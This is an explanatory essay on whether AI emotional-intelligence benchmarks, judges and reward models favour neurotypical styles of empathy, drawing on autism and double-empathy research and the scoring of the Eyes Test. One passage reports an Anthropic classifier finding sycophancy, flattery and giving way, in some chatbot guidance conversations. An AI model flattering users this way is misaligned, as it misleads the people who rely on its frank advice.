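# Do emotional intelligence evaluations for AI encode neurotypical norms of empathy?

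## Empathy, autism and the testing of AI models

Emotional intelligence evaluations for AI test how well a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, recognises and responds to people's feelings. Some tests compare the model's answers with an answer key. In others, people or other models rate its replies for warmth or understanding, and developers can train later models on the same kind of rating. Either way, somebody has to decide what counts as a good answer. Autism research is relevant because psychologists have long disagreed about whether autistic people lack empathy or whether the people measuring it mistook the habits of the non-autistic majority for empathy itself. The AI tests may likewise treat the communication style of most non-autistic people as the correct one.

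### What empathy means

Researchers have no standard definition of empathy, and *Empathy AI in healthcare* draws on a review of 43 definitions. Most separate cognitive empathy, which is understanding what another person feels, from affective empathy, which is sharing that feeling or being moved by it. *Convergent Neural Correlates of Empathy and Anxiety During Socioemotional Processing* describes the contrast as "I understand what you feel" versus "I feel what you feel". A third type, expressed empathy, consists of the words and behaviour by which someone shows empathy. Barrett-Lennard's model, summarised in *Proxy patients' perceptions of genetic counselor empathy responses*, adds received empathy, the extent to which the other person takes those words as a sign of understanding.

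In a hypothetical example, a woman tells a friend that her manager has passed her over for promotion a second time. The friend works out that she is more humiliated than angry (cognitive empathy) and feels distressed himself (affective empathy). He might say, "I'm so sorry, that must really hurt," or he might say, "Did they give reasons? Send me the feedback and we'll go through it tonight." His understanding and feelings are the same in both cases, and only the way he expresses them differs. Whether she sees the condolence or the practical offer as empathy depends on her.

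In *Autism and empathy*, an editorial for the journal *Autism*, Fletcher-Watson and Bird divide empathy into four steps: noticing that someone feels something, interpreting the feeling correctly, feeling it too, and responding. They think some autistic people may differ in noticing and interpreting, but argue that the feeling itself is no different in autism. They see the most room for misjudgement in the response, because the non-autistic majority decides which responses are expected, and a person who responds differently can look unfeeling. The problem is worse with a chatbot, because a rater who reads its reply has nothing else to judge.

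### Autistic communication, and two accounts of it

A neurotype is a broad cognitive and social style, such as autistic or non-autistic. Neurotypical people have the neurotype of the majority, though studies often use the word loosely for anyone who reports no diagnosis. Neurodivergent people have a different neurotype, as in autism, ADHD or dyslexia. *A transdiagnostic approach to neurodiversity in a representative population sample* explains the distinction as one of frequency, with the neurotypical profile being the more common one. Praslova (2026), in *Fair foundations*, adds that what counts as normal depends on the culture, and that Viking raiders and modern Canadians would have picked out different profiles.

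The National Autistic Society's *Autism and communication* lists differences that research has linked to autism. Autistic people may use more direct and precise language, which others sometimes hear as blunt, and may pause without saying "um". They may find it harder to read facial expressions or to follow irony and idiom. One participant in *Collaborative Job Seeking for People with Autism*, who identified himself as on the autism spectrum, described autistic people as "very literal thinkers" who get confused when someone says one thing and means another. *Communication in Autistic Adults* (de Marchena, Cuneo and colleagues, 2025) reports that autistic people often consider it polite to ask questions that confirm mutual understanding, while non-autistic people often take the same questions as rude or as a challenge to authority. Over four months of smartphone records, the autistic participants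 in *Real world evidence for altered communication patterns in individuals with autism* preferred written to verbal communication, and writing is how most people talk to a chatbot.

These are tendencies in a very mixed group. In long-term studies that de Marchena and colleagues review, between 35% and 46% of adults diagnosed in childhood took the version of a standard assessment meant for people who do not use phrase speech. Most autism research excludes such people. Among verbally fluent adults, the same review finds little or no overall difference in how accurately autistic and non-autistic people recognise emotions in faces, which does not fit easily with the National Autistic Society's list. Some of the variation is associated with alexithymia, a difficulty in identifying and describing one's own emotions that is more common among autistic people but is not part of autism. Some autistic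 people also mask, hiding autistic traits or imitating non-autistic behaviour to be accepted. So statements about what "autistic people" prefer usually describe an average, often of fluent adults.

The older explanation of these differences is that the difficulty lies within the autistic person. Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith (1985), in *Does the autistic child have a "theory of mind"?*, proposed that autistic children lack a theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs to other people and predict their behaviour from those beliefs. (Researchers also call this mentalizing, and extend it to what others want and feel.) They presented this lack as a specific cognitive deficit that could explain a crucial part of the social impairment in autism. According to *The Behavioral Presentation of Autistic Adults in a Forensic Interview*, the current American diagnostic manual still describes autism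 in terms of sustained "deficits" in social communication and interaction.

Damian Milton, an autistic autism researcher, gave the best-known reply in *On the ontological status of autism* (2012). He described a "double empathy problem", a "disjuncture in reciprocity between two differently disposed social actors". On this view, misunderstanding arises from the interaction and both people experience it, but the non-autistic person finds it unusual while the autistic person finds it routine. Milton granted that autistic people often lack insight into neurotypical perceptions and culture. He held that the reverse is equally true, and that many autistic people have learned more about neurotypical society than its members have learned about them, perhaps because they had to. He wrote that when neurotypical people confidently "empathise" with an autistic person, they are often wildly inaccurate,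 and the autistic person can find the attempt invasive, especially when they object and the other person carries on. He also rejected the assumption that a social situation has a fixed subtext that a competent person can read, because the people in it create the subtext together. His paper was a short theoretical essay, and experiments on his thesis came later.

### Why developers measure emotional intelligence, and how

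Many people now bring personal troubles to chatbots. Gawel (2026), in *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support*, reported that nearly a third of adults who use generative AI had turned to it for emotional support, coping advice or other help with their mental health. Among users in severe psychological distress, the share was almost half. Sandle (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming part of teenage mental health support*, reported a far lower figure, nearly 3% of adolescents surveyed in England, though use was markedly higher among marginalised and vulnerable young people. The two figures can both be right, because the larger one covers only people who already use generative AI.

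*Introducing AttuneBench*, which presents a recent test, lists what can go wrong in such conversations, including missed signs of escalating distress and validation of harmful behaviour. A June 2026 survey of 3,488 US adults found that more Americans think chatbots hurt than help people who use them for social and mental health support (Yam et al., 2026, *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness*). A developer that wants to improve a model's handling of these conversations, or to show that it has improved, needs some way to measure it.

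Models are usually tested with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method. A rubric is a written list of criteria for scoring. The scorer may be a person or an LLM judge, a language model that scores or compares other models' answers. In *EQ-Bench 3*, for example, models take part in difficult roleplays. The judge, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, compares their performances in pairs, and the results are used to calculate an Elo score, a type of rating used in chess.

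Developers use reward models to train chatbots. People choose between pairs of answers, the reward model learns to predict their choices, and developers then adjust the chatbot so that its answers get higher predicted scores. This training passes people's preferences on to the chatbot, whereas a benchmark only records preferences.

Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, has used a rubric with an automatic judge to study how people seek personal guidance. It sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026 and used a classifier to detect sycophancy, meaning flattery and giving way. The criteria, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), included whether Claude held its position when challenged and spoke frankly regardless of what the person wanted to hear. The classifier found sycophancy in 9% of the guidance conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38%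 of those about spirituality. This rubric rewards bluntness, or at least does not penalise it, so not every evaluation of a chatbot's manner favours soothing. Anthropic says it is an open question what good guidance from AI means and how to measure it.

### Where a norm can enter

*Introducing AttuneBench* argues that only the person in a conversation knows what they felt and what reply they wanted, but existing benchmarks rely on substitutes such as outside annotators, LLM judges and pre-written answers. A majority norm could enter through any of these substitutes, through the definition of empathy, or through the averaging of preferences.

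*From Encoding to Generation* (Bollepally, Yamauchi and West, 2026) defines affective empathy in a language model as the capacity to generate a response "appropriately aligned with" or responsive to the other person's state. In most psychology the term refers to a feeling, but this definition applies it to a suitable reply, so someone has to decide which replies are suitable. Bollepally and colleagues measured how strongly the internal representation of a text in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model, aligned with a given emotion. The average alignment with the user's emotion fell from 0.239 for the user's message to 0.125 for the model's reply, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, and it fell furthest when the user was furious. They had told the model to answer as a medical assistant in one or two sentences, which may have made its replies less emotional. A reply that addresses the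 cause of the anger but not the anger itself would probably show a large drop on this measure. A similarity score can't determine whether such a reply is less empathic, because that depends on which norms of empathy are applied.

Definitions also appear as instructions or coding schemes. In *Distilling Empathy from Large Language Models* (2025), the prompt explains cognitive, affective and compassionate empathy and asks a model to rewrite a reply so that it has "higher empathetic quality" on all three. It doesn't specify what higher quality sounds like, so that is left to the model. Several studies in the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) score text with a framework named EPITOME, which covers emotional reactions such as warmth and concern, interpretations that convey understanding, and explorations that ask to learn more. In the invented promotion example, "I'm so sorry" is an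 emotional reaction and "Did they give reasons?" is an exploration. The offer to go through the feedback that evening has no category of its own, though a generous coder might count it as care.

Neurotypical norms can enter a test more obviously through its answer key. Whoever writes the key decides beforehand which emotion a character feels or which reply is best. Some tests instead use consensus scoring, where the correct answer is the one most people give, or an average of their answers. Autistic people are a small minority of any general sample, so their answers would barely change the key even if they all agreed. And if Milton is right that people create the subtext of a situation together, a key to that subtext may record how one group would have created it.

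Raters judge replies by their own norms of politeness, and they will probably mark down a clarifying question if they hear it as a challenge rather than a courtesy. It therefore matters who the raters were and whether anybody asked about their neurotype. An LLM judge can have the same tendency in a less obvious form, because it learned what counts as a warm or cold reply from text that people wrote and ratings that people gave. A rubric can correct or strengthen that tendency, depending on who writes the criteria.

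Averaging can produce a norm even when every rater is careful and fair. Suppose, in another invented case, that 90 of 100 people prefer the condolence and the other ten prefer the practical offer. A reward model that gives each reply a single score for everyone will rank the condolence higher, and a chatbot trained on that score will learn to offer condolences to all 100 people. The ten are not mistaken, and some of them may well be non-autistic, since plenty of neurotypical people would rather have help with the feedback.

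All of this can affect both how a model reads people, for instance whether it takes a terse message from an autistic user as anger, and how it replies. A benchmark that has the model name a character's emotion tests how it reads people, while one that rates the model's consolations tests how it replies. We can infer little about either ability from evidence about the other.

### Three claims that need separate evidence

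The charge that AI evaluations "encode neurotypical norms" can mean at least three things, and they are not equally easy to establish.

The most modest claim is that an evaluation reflects majority norms. Supporting it would mean checking who wrote the answer key, who did the rating and which definition they used, and ideally giving the same items to autistic people and comparing the answers. The claim is probably true of many tests of social judgement, and it is not automatically a criticism. Suppose an autistic employee asks a chatbot how a blunt email will strike her non-autistic manager. She needs a model that knows the majority's conventions.

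The stronger claim, that an evaluation scores other styles as wrong, requires more evidence than who the raters were. An answer key can come entirely from non-autistic people and still match the answers autistic people would give, as the findings on facial emotion suggest it sometimes might. The direct test is to vary the style while holding understanding constant. For example, a judge could score two replies that show equal understanding of the situation, one of them plain and practical, to see whether the plain one loses marks.

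The last claim is that people are harmed as a result. A low leaderboard score harms someone only if it shapes a model, the model then treats a person differently, and that person is worse off, perhaps because the chatbot misreads her or because she feels she must mask her autistic traits to get a useful answer. Only evidence from users can show whether they are worse off, and an autistic user may like the high-scoring style. A bad experience with a chatbot also doesn't show that an evaluation caused it, since the cause could equally be the text the model first learned from or the instructions a company wrote for its product.

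## Does misunderstanding between autistic and non-autistic people run both ways?

Milton's double empathy thesis predicts that autistic and non-autistic people misread each other, that conversations across neurotypes go worse than conversations within them, and that two autistic people understand each other about as well as two non-autistic people do. There is fairly good evidence that non-autistic people misread autistic people. The evidence that sharing a neurotype helps looked strong in 2020 but looks much weaker now.

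### A story passed from person to person

In *Autistic peer-to-peer information transfer is highly effective* (2020), Crompton, Ropar and colleagues reported what they described as the first direct experimental test of whether autistic people communicate successfully with each other. They used a diffusion chain, a laboratory version of the game Telephone, in which people pass a message along a line and see what is left at the end. The 72 adult participants formed nine chains of eight. Three chains were all autistic, three were all non-autistic, and three alternated between the two. Everyone knew which kind of chain they were in.

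A researcher read a short story about a bear on a surreal adventure to the first person in a chain of eight. Each person retold what they remembered to the next, with only the two of them in the room, and the eighth told the story aloud with nobody listening. Each person's score was the number of the story's 30 details they included in their retelling. The researchers had made the plot hard to predict and left out social content, so a good score depended on memory, clear telling and attentive listening, and hardly at all on insight into the characters.

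The autistic chains averaged 12.96 details and the non-autistic chains 12.40, a difference well within chance. The mixed chains averaged 8.92, significantly fewer than either. These results are evidence against the view that autism is a general deficit in communication, because such a deficit should have made the all-autistic chains do worst.

It is less clear where the mixed chains lost their details. Crompton and colleagues wrote that information deteriorated faster in the mixed chains, but in their own regression those chains lost about 1.6 details per person, compared with 2.15 in the non-autistic chains. On the fitted lines, the mixed chains were already behind at the first teller, who passed on between 14 and 15 details, compared with about 20 in the non-autistic chains. By the eighth person the gap had shrunk to one or two. Every mixed chain began with a non-autistic person who, like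 the first person in every other chain, had heard the story from a researcher.

Crompton and colleagues suggest that these first tellers may have felt anxious about talking to an autistic partner, or may have simplified the story for them. That would be an effect of mixing neurotypes, but it would come from what the speaker left out, not from the listener's failure to understand. But there were only three of these first tellers, and the gap would look the same if all three simply had poor memories for stories. The first tellers can't be the whole explanation, because the mixed chains also kept a smaller share of what their first teller had passed on (52% on average, compared with 59% in non-autistic chains and 64% in autistic ones).

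Participants also rated their rapport with their neighbours in the chain, scoring the interaction for ease, enjoyment, success, friendliness and awkwardness. Non-autistic chains reported more rapport than mixed chains. The evidence that autistic chains also reported more rapport than mixed chains was weaker. The team used Bayes factors, which measure how much better the data fit a difference between groups than no difference. When people rated the person who had told them the story, the factor was 5.86, which counts as moderate evidence that autistic chains had more rapport. When they rated the person they had told it to, it was 0.57, which slightly favours no difference.

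### The larger replication

Crompton, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Information transfer within and between autistic and non-autistic people*, repeated the experiment in Edinburgh, Nottingham and Dallas with 311 adults, 154 of them autistic, in 54 chains of six people. The journal accepted their plan before they recruited anyone, which kept them from adjusting the hypotheses to fit the results. This time each chain passed on two passages of 30 details, a new surreal story and a factual text about an obscure scientific topic. Half the mixed chains began with an autistic person. The researchers did not tell about a third of the participants which kind of chain they were in.

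The replication did not reproduce the effect on information transfer. Autistic, non-autistic and mixed chains did not differ significantly on either passage. A model that ignored the type of chain fitted the data better, by a factor of about 8 for the story and 125 for the factual text, which is evidence of no difference and not just a failure to find one. In the one unexpected result, autistic chains lost details of the fictional story somewhat faster than non-autistic chains, but this only just passed the usual significance threshold (p = 0.042), and the team reported nothing similar for the factual text.

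This result is a problem for both accounts of autism. The autistic adults passed on information about as accurately as the non-autistic adults, which would be unexpected if autistic people had a general communication deficit. *Study sheds light on how autistic people communicate* (2025), a University of Edinburgh news item about the research, described communication by the two groups as "just as successful". But if chains that mix autistic and non-autistic people do just as well, the experiment no longer supports the claim that a mismatch of neurotypes damages communication.

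The rapport result was only partly replicated. On a 500-point scale, tellers in non-autistic chains rated their rapport about 36 points higher than those in mixed chains and about 33 points higher than those in autistic chains. Listeners showed the same pattern with smaller gaps, and for them the difference between non-autistic and autistic chains fell just short of significance. The autistic and mixed chains were therefore two or three points apart. Crompton and colleagues write in their discussion that autistic people "particularly enjoyed talking to other autistic people", but in their results they call the difference between autistic and mixed chains negligible.

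The team notes that autistic people may underrate rapport because of a history of difficult interactions. If so, an all-autistic chain contains twice as many low raters as a mixed one, and the two could have equal average ratings even if people in the all-autistic chain had a better experience. The data can't settle this without comparing the same autistic person's ratings of autistic and non-autistic partners.

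Crompton and colleagues suggest that the two experiments may have disagreed because the second had a more varied sample, in which differences of age, gender and ethnicity could have obscured the effect of neurotype. Its participants were also younger, with an average age in the late twenties instead of the late thirties, and younger autistic people may mask more. Knowing a partner's neurotype does not seem to explain the disagreement, since telling people raised listeners' rapport by about 20 points but made a negligible difference to how many details they passed on. The first experiment's nine chains may simply have been too few. Both experiments recruited fluent speakers, and the autistic participants in the second had an average IQ of 118, so neither result extends to autistic people who don't speak or who have an intellectual disability.

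### Reading autistic people's feelings and thoughts

How well people retell a story about a bear measures communication, but hardly empathy. Other experiments come closer to measuring empathy by asking people what someone else is feeling or thinking.

*Do you feel me?* (Cheang, Skjevling and colleagues, 2024) summarises several earlier studies. In one, Sheppard and colleagues (2016) showed non-autistic people short silent videos of someone reacting to a joke, a wait, a story or a compliment. The viewers found it significantly harder to work out which situation the person was in when that person was autistic. Yet in three of the four situations they judged the autistic people just as expressive as the non-autistic people, which suggests that they could see the reactions but had trouble interpreting them.

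Edey and colleagues, also in 2016, asked autistic and non-autistic people to animate triangles coaxing, mocking, seducing or surprising each other, then asked other people to guess which it was. Non-autistic viewers did better with animations by non-autistic people. Autistic viewers did equally well with both, so they showed no advantage in reading their own group. In a study of photographed faces, autistic observers were as poor as non-autistic observers at recognising autistic people's expressions. One possible reason is that these expressions vary so much from person to person that being autistic is little help in reading them.

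Cheang and colleagues wanted a more lifelike test than photographs and triangles, so they measured empathic accuracy, which is how closely one person's judgement of another's feelings matches the other person's own report. Their 81 participants, drawn from the general population, watched ten clips of people describing events in their own lives. Each clip concerned anger, fear, happiness, sadness or something neutral. Viewers continuously rated the strength of the speaker's emotion as each clip played, and the researchers correlated those ratings with the speaker's own.

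The average correlation for sadness was 0.91 with non-autistic speakers and 0.86 with autistic speakers. For happiness it was 0.87 and 0.78. The differences for anger, fear and the neutral clips were not significant. Viewers did not know who was autistic, so their attitudes to the diagnosis can't explain the gap. They reported stronger bodily feelings while watching the autistic speakers, particularly for anger and fear. Viewers with more autistic traits were no better at following the autistic speakers.

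These correlations are high for both groups, so people who misjudge autistic emotion by this amount still follow it quite well. The larger problem is that the clips featured only two autistic and two non-autistic speakers, so one autistic speaker with an unusually even voice could have produced much of the difference.

*Mutual (Mis)Understanding* reports a more demanding test, in which 106 adults, 55 of them autistic, watched videos of conversations between an autistic and a non-autistic person and guessed what each was thinking. The researchers scored the guesses against what the people in the videos had written down as their actual thoughts. Autistic viewers did no better with autistic people than with non-autistic people, which counts against the idea that sharing a neurotype helps. They were also less accurate than non-autistic viewers about both. Both groups of viewers said that autistic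 people were harder to read, although their guesses about autistic people were not significantly worse. The autistic people in the videos were all talking to non-autistic partners, so they may have been masking, which would make their thoughts harder for anyone to guess.

Some findings do suggest that people understand each other better when both are autistic or both are non-autistic. Crompton and colleagues cite studies in which autistic observers predicted the movements of autistic people better than those of non-autistic people, and the reverse was true of non-autistic observers. They also cite evidence that non-autistic people overestimate how self-centred autistic people are, and that some say they helped an autistic partner when the record of the interaction shows no helpful behaviour.

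In *A cross-cultural examination of bi-directional mentalising* (2025), Bianca Schuster and her colleagues concluded that common measures of social cognition have limited validity across cultures. They studied how autistic and non-autistic adults read each other in Britain and Japan, with about 25 people in each of the four groups, according to PsyPost's *New research challenges Western assumptions about autistic social cognition*. They also concluded that their results did not mean Japanese autistic adults were superior at mentalizing.

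Even so, the idea that only one side misreads the other has lost support among its former defenders. Baron-Cohen, who co-wrote the 1985 paper on theory of mind, also co-wrote a 2026 study of empathic accuracy towards autistic and non-autistic people. In the accompanying release, British Friends of the Hebrew University's *When We Misread Autistic People* (2026), the researchers say they hope to move beyond assumptions that autistic people are solely responsible for communication difficulties.

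### The signals of rapport

People can enjoy a conversation without showing it in a way that outsiders recognise. In *Non-autistic observers both detect and demonstrate the double empathy problem*, Jones, Botha and colleagues (2023) showed 102 non-autistic students recordings of 43 five-minute conversations between strangers getting to know each other. Fourteen were between non-autistic people, 16 were between autistic people and 13 were mixed. All the speakers were men, and the students did not know who was autistic.

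On a scale from 1 to 8, the observers gave non-autistic pairs 5.13 for smoothness, autistic pairs 4.72 and mixed pairs 4.60. They rated their own enjoyment of watching in the same order, at 4.83, 4.17 and 3.90. Mixed pairs scored lowest on both measures, as Milton's thesis predicts, but their scores differed significantly only from those of non-autistic pairs, not from those of autistic pairs. The observers saw no significant difference in awkwardness or intimacy between any of the pairings. The men who had talked to an autistic partner tended to rate him more favourably than the observers did.

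Observers of the 2020 participants had seemed more perceptive. Those 72 people also built towers from spaghetti and plasticine and made animal shapes from a puzzle toy. *Neurotype-Matching, but Not Being Autistic, Influences Self and Observer Ratings* reports that a shared neurotype affected how much rapport both participants and observers perceived. Because these were the same people as in the original chains, the result does not independently support the original finding.

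*Investigating Markers of Rapport in Autistic and Nonautistic Interactions* coded participants' behaviour in videos of the 2020 chains to see what people did when they got on well. It left out the last pair in each chain because their interactions were too short, so it covered 63 people in 18 pairs of each kind. The behaviours included mutual gaze and backchannels, the small sounds such as "mhm" and "ah" that listeners make to show attention. According to de Marchena and colleagues' summary, higher rapport went with more mutual gaze and backchannelling in non-autistic pairs, but with less of both in autistic pairs.

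If this is right, the same behaviour can be a good sign in one conversation and a bad sign in another, and a checklist that gives points for eye contact would roughly reverse the ranking of the autistic pairs. But the finding is a correlation from 54 short interactions on an artificial task. Autistic people who felt at ease may have stopped performing the signals that non-autistic people expect, or having to perform them may have made the interaction less pleasant, and we can't tell which from this study.

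Conversational timing also differs. *Consistently longer silent gaps in autistic speaker pairs across three conversational contexts* found longer gaps in all three contexts, though pairs varied considerably. The researchers warn against treating a difference in behaviour as a difficulty in communicating. A non-autistic listener may take a long gap as a sign of boredom or disagreement.

In *The social self*, Vogeley, Wünsche and Jording (2026) suggest that these differences cause so much trouble because of what they call "double invisibility". Non-autistic people produce many nonverbal signals and expect many back, while autistic people produce and expect fewer. Neither group is aware of doing this, so when an interaction goes wrong, neither person can say why. The idea fits the findings on gaze and silence, but Vogeley and colleagues present it as a concept and did not test it in an experiment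 of their own.

Recruiting autistic observers does not remove bias from the ratings. Crompton and colleagues note that autistic observers, like non-autistic ones, tend to rate autistic adults in videos less favourably than they rate non-autistic adults, so the researchers used participants' own ratings of rapport instead of outside judges. They also rejected automated measures, because machine-learning tools can reproduce the same bias.

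### The dispute over the theory

In *The double empathy problem*, Livingston, Hargitai and Shah (2024) argue that research on the thesis has problems that begin before data collection. They call it a striking example of a weak "derivation chain", the psychologist Paul Meehl's term for the steps from a theory to a result. Researchers define a concept, find a measure that captures it, work out what the measure should show if the theory is true, and then test that prediction. If the definition is loose, the later steps are too, and the result neither supports the theory nor counts against it.

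Livingston and colleagues find the definition of double empathy very loose. The thesis has "empathy" in its name, but its supporters mostly write about disjuncture and shared understanding, and don't use a well-recognised definition of empathy. Livingston and colleagues also accuse the field of the "jingle-jangle" fallacy, which means treating different things as the same because they share a name, or the same thing as different because it has two names. For example, the experiments above use recall of a story, a correlation with a speaker's ratings and enjoyment of a conversation as evidence about double empathy, yet a pair of people could easily do well on one and badly on another.

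In *Do we have more empathy for people who are similar to us?*, an article for general readers in The Conversation, the critics add that the research has concentrated on autism and neglected other differences that affect empathy between groups, such as gender. They also worry about clinicians and teachers acting on the idea too early. But according to *In Defense of the Double Empathy Problem Hypothesis* (Bollen and van Grunsven, 2025), the critics accept that the evidence supports one half of the thesis, that non-autistic people have trouble empathising with autistic people.

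Bollen and van Grunsven, philosophers of technology, reply that the critics apply a double standard. Bollen's earlier review of autism research found 31 conceptualisations of empathy, so the rival view, that autistic people have an empathy deficit, is no better defined. Measures of this deficit often treat non-autistic behaviour such as eye contact as a sign of empathy, which guarantees that many autistic people will score badly. This is a strong objection to the deficit view, but it does little to support double empathy, because both theories could be badly defined.

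They respond to the disappointing experiments by arguing that trouble between two autistic people does not contradict the thesis, because autistic people grow up surrounded by non-autistic norms, learn to mask, and get few chances to practise understanding each other. *All the workplace is a stage* makes a similar argument about work. It acknowledges the criticism that studies have not shown that people interact more smoothly with others of their own neurotype, and attributes this to pressure from neurotypical norms, which neurodivergent people feel even in each other's company.

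Non-autistic norms may well affect conversations between two autistic people, but this explanation makes it very hard to refute the prediction that autistic people understand each other well, because any awkward conversation can be attributed to those norms while a smooth one counts as support. Testing the prediction would require measuring masking and checking whether autistic pairs who mask less understand each other better. Crompton and colleagues suggest including a masking questionnaire in future experiments, which would be a start.

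Bollen and van Grunsven also object to the critics prioritizing numbers, and they doubt that quantitative measures can capture empathy at all. They count as evidence the many accounts in which autistic people describe empathizing easily with one another. Crompton and colleagues likewise cite several studies in which autistic people said they felt more comfortable and relaxed with other autistic people. Such accounts are about the best possible evidence of how a conversation felt, but they are weaker evidence of accuracy, since a person can feel understood by someone who has the facts wrong. The difference matters more to someone who needs a doctor to understand their symptoms correctly than to someone looking for comfort, who may care mostly about feeling understood.

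Their last argument is that the deficit view has dehumanised autistic people and helped to justify harmful attempts to cure them, and that this ethical concern should count in favour of the alternative if the evidence is otherwise even. This is a good reason to be careful about calling anyone unempathic, but it isn't evidence about whether two autistic people understand each other better than a mixed pair does.

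### What this means for tests of AI models

Autistic and non-autistic people show rapport differently, and this premise matters most for AI evaluation. It is also better supported than the claim that autistic people are especially good at understanding each other. Studies of gaze, listening signals and silence support it, as does the difference in how people take clarifying questions, and none of this evidence depends on the other claim. Even if sceptics are right to doubt that claim, a test that measures empathy by one group's signals would still misjudge people who use other signals.

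Some of this mismatch may disappear when people exchange text with a chatbot, however. Most of these studies concern faces, voices and timing, and a written reply has no gaze or "mhm". Jones and colleagues note that non-autistic people form poor first impressions of autistic people, but not when they only read a transcript. Vogeley and colleagues suggest that written exchanges may suit some autistic people because nobody has to process several signals at once, though they add that missing signals can also create ambiguity.

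The nearest thing to a backchannel in a chatbot's reply is probably an acknowledging phrase, such as the "I'm so sorry" in the invented promotion example. The research on rapport gives a reason to doubt that everyone wants such phrases. But none of these studies compared written replies of this kind, so they don't show which replies autistic people would choose.

The claim that communication is equally good within each group is contested. Both diffusion-chain experiments found that autistic adults pass on information to each other about as well as non-autistic adults do, but their results differ on whether information passes less well in mixed groups. The studies of faces and thoughts found no advantage for autistic people in reading other autistic people. The evidence therefore gives little reason to expect autistic annotators, one obvious remedy, to label the emotions in autistic people's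 messages more accurately than anyone else would. Asking autistic people which replies they would want for themselves is a different task, because it doesn't require them to infer what someone else thinks or feels.

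## How tests of mindreading and empathy decide what is correct

AI researchers have borrowed psychologists' tests of how well people read each other's minds, along with their ways of scoring them. In many of these tests, people judge a stranger's feelings, but nobody has asked the stranger, so the designers need another source of correct answers. Questionnaires in which people describe their own empathy don't need an answer key, but someone still decides which descriptions count as empathic.

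### How the Eyes Test got its answers

The most popular test of mentalizing in adults is the Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test, or Eyes Test. Young (2025), in *The 'Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test' may be less robust*, reports that researchers have used it in more than 1,500 studies and translated it into at least 39 languages. It consists of 36 black-and-white photographs of actors, cropped to show only the eyes. *How to read 'Reading the Mind in the Eyes'* (2022) traces them to commercial magazines of the 1990s. For each photograph, the person taking the test chooses which of four words best describes what the actor is thinking or feeling. For one photograph, the words are "aghast", "baffled", "distrustful" and "terrified". Each correct answer earns one point, so guessing at random would earn about nine points.

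Baron-Cohen, Wheelwright and colleagues (2001) made the test harder in *The "Reading the Mind in the Eyes" Test Revised Version*. Their first version, from 1997, had paired each photograph with two opposite words, such as "sympathetic" and "unsympathetic". In the revision, they removed basic emotions such as happiness and fear, and tried to choose distractors with the same emotional tone as the target word. This spread out the scores but made the answers more debatable. People who agree that a man doesn't look happy may disagree about whether he looks nervous or suspicious, two of the options for one photograph.

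Baron-Cohen and Wheelwright wrote the target words and distractors themselves, then showed the items to eight judges, four men and four women. An item passed if at least five judges picked the target and no more than two picked the same distractor. When an item failed, the researchers changed its words and tried it on new judges, repeating this until all 40 items had passed.

They then gave the 40 items to 225 people: 122 members of the public in Exeter and Cambridge and 103 Cambridge undergraduates. They kept an item if at least half of these people picked the target and no more than a quarter picked any one distractor, thresholds that they admit were arbitrary. Four photographs failed. On one of them, 40% of people chose a distractor and 32% chose the target. The researchers dropped that photograph, although by their own method the distractor was a better answer than the target. They explained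 that they relied on consensus because there is "no objective method" for identifying a mental state from an expression.

### What a wrong answer means

A wrong answer on the Eyes Test is therefore a word that no more than a quarter of this British sample chose. Nobody asked the actors what they were feeling, and since they were probably posing, their answers might not have shown which word was correct. On the photograph with the least agreement, 52% chose the target word, so almost half of the people who helped set the answer key would have got that question wrong.

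Even this much agreement depends on giving people a list of words to choose from. *It's past time to stop using the Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test*, an article in The Transmitter by Wendy Higgins and her colleagues, describes a 2019 study in which people looked at the photographs and answered in their own words. Fewer than 10% of their answers meant roughly the same as the official one, and only 40% had the same emotional tone (positive, negative or neutral). In the usual multiple-choice version, people get about 70% right.

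Higgins and colleagues cite another study in which people rated the tone of each photographed expression without seeing any words. On average, they rated the "distrustful" expression as positive. Yet 79% of the original sample had chosen "distrustful" for that photograph, where all four options were negative. Higgins and colleagues suggest that people may work by elimination and settle on the "least bad" option.

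Someone who does this well is good at guessing which word other people will choose. That is a real social skill and may overlap with understanding the actor, but the score can't separate the two. An AI benchmark with this kind of answer key would reward a model for predicting the majority's word, even if the majority was wrong about the person.

The 15 autistic men in the 2001 study scored 21.9 on average, significantly lower than each of the other groups: the general public (26.2), the students (28.0) and 14 other people with similar IQs to the autistic men (30.9). But the IQ-matched group outscored the public by 4.7 points, slightly more than the 4.3-point gap between the public and the autistic men, although with so few people the 4.7-point gap was not significant. Scores also varied about twice as much among the autistic men as in the other groups, which suggests that several of them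 did as well as a typical member of the public.

On seven of the 36 photographs, a larger share of the autistic men than of the public chose the target. On others they were far behind. For example, when the options were "joking", "insisting", "amused" and "relaxed", only a third of the autistic men chose the target, compared with 73% of the public. Baron-Cohen and colleagues published how many of the autistic men chose each target, but not which words the rest chose. The rest were probably unsure what the face showed if their answers were spread across the three distractors, but if most of them chose the same word, the test was scoring a small consensus of their own as an error.

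### Vocabulary and alexithymia

The options include words like "despondent", "incredulous" and "imploring", so the test also draws on vocabulary. *A psychometric analysis of the reading the mind in the eyes test* (Olderbak, Wilhelm and colleagues, 2015) found that scores on a shortened version were strongly related to vocabulary and only moderately related to cognitive empathy. *Empirical Failures of the Claim That Autistic People Lack a Theory of Mind* (Gernsbacher and Yergeau, 2019) cites research in which vocabulary and grammar accounted for nearly half the variation in Eyes Test scores.

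Baron-Cohen and colleagues anticipated this problem and supplied a glossary. No participant was unsure of more than two words, and scores did not correlate with IQ. This makes it unlikely that the autistic men scored lower simply because they didn't know the words. But a person can know what "nervous" and "suspicious" mean and still distinguish between them differently from most people.

Another explanation is alexithymia, or difficulty identifying one's own emotions. On this account, alexithymia causes the trouble some autistic people have recognising emotions, and autistic people without it should do as well as anyone else. Oakley, Brewer and colleagues (2016), in *Theory of Mind Is Not Theory of Emotion*, tested this by comparing 19 autistic adults with 23 non-autistic adults who had similar levels of alexithymia. The two groups scored almost the same on the Eyes Test, 26.3 and 26.7. When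 the researchers instead divided everyone by alexithymia, the people with severe alexithymia averaged 24.7 and the rest 27.4, a significant difference.

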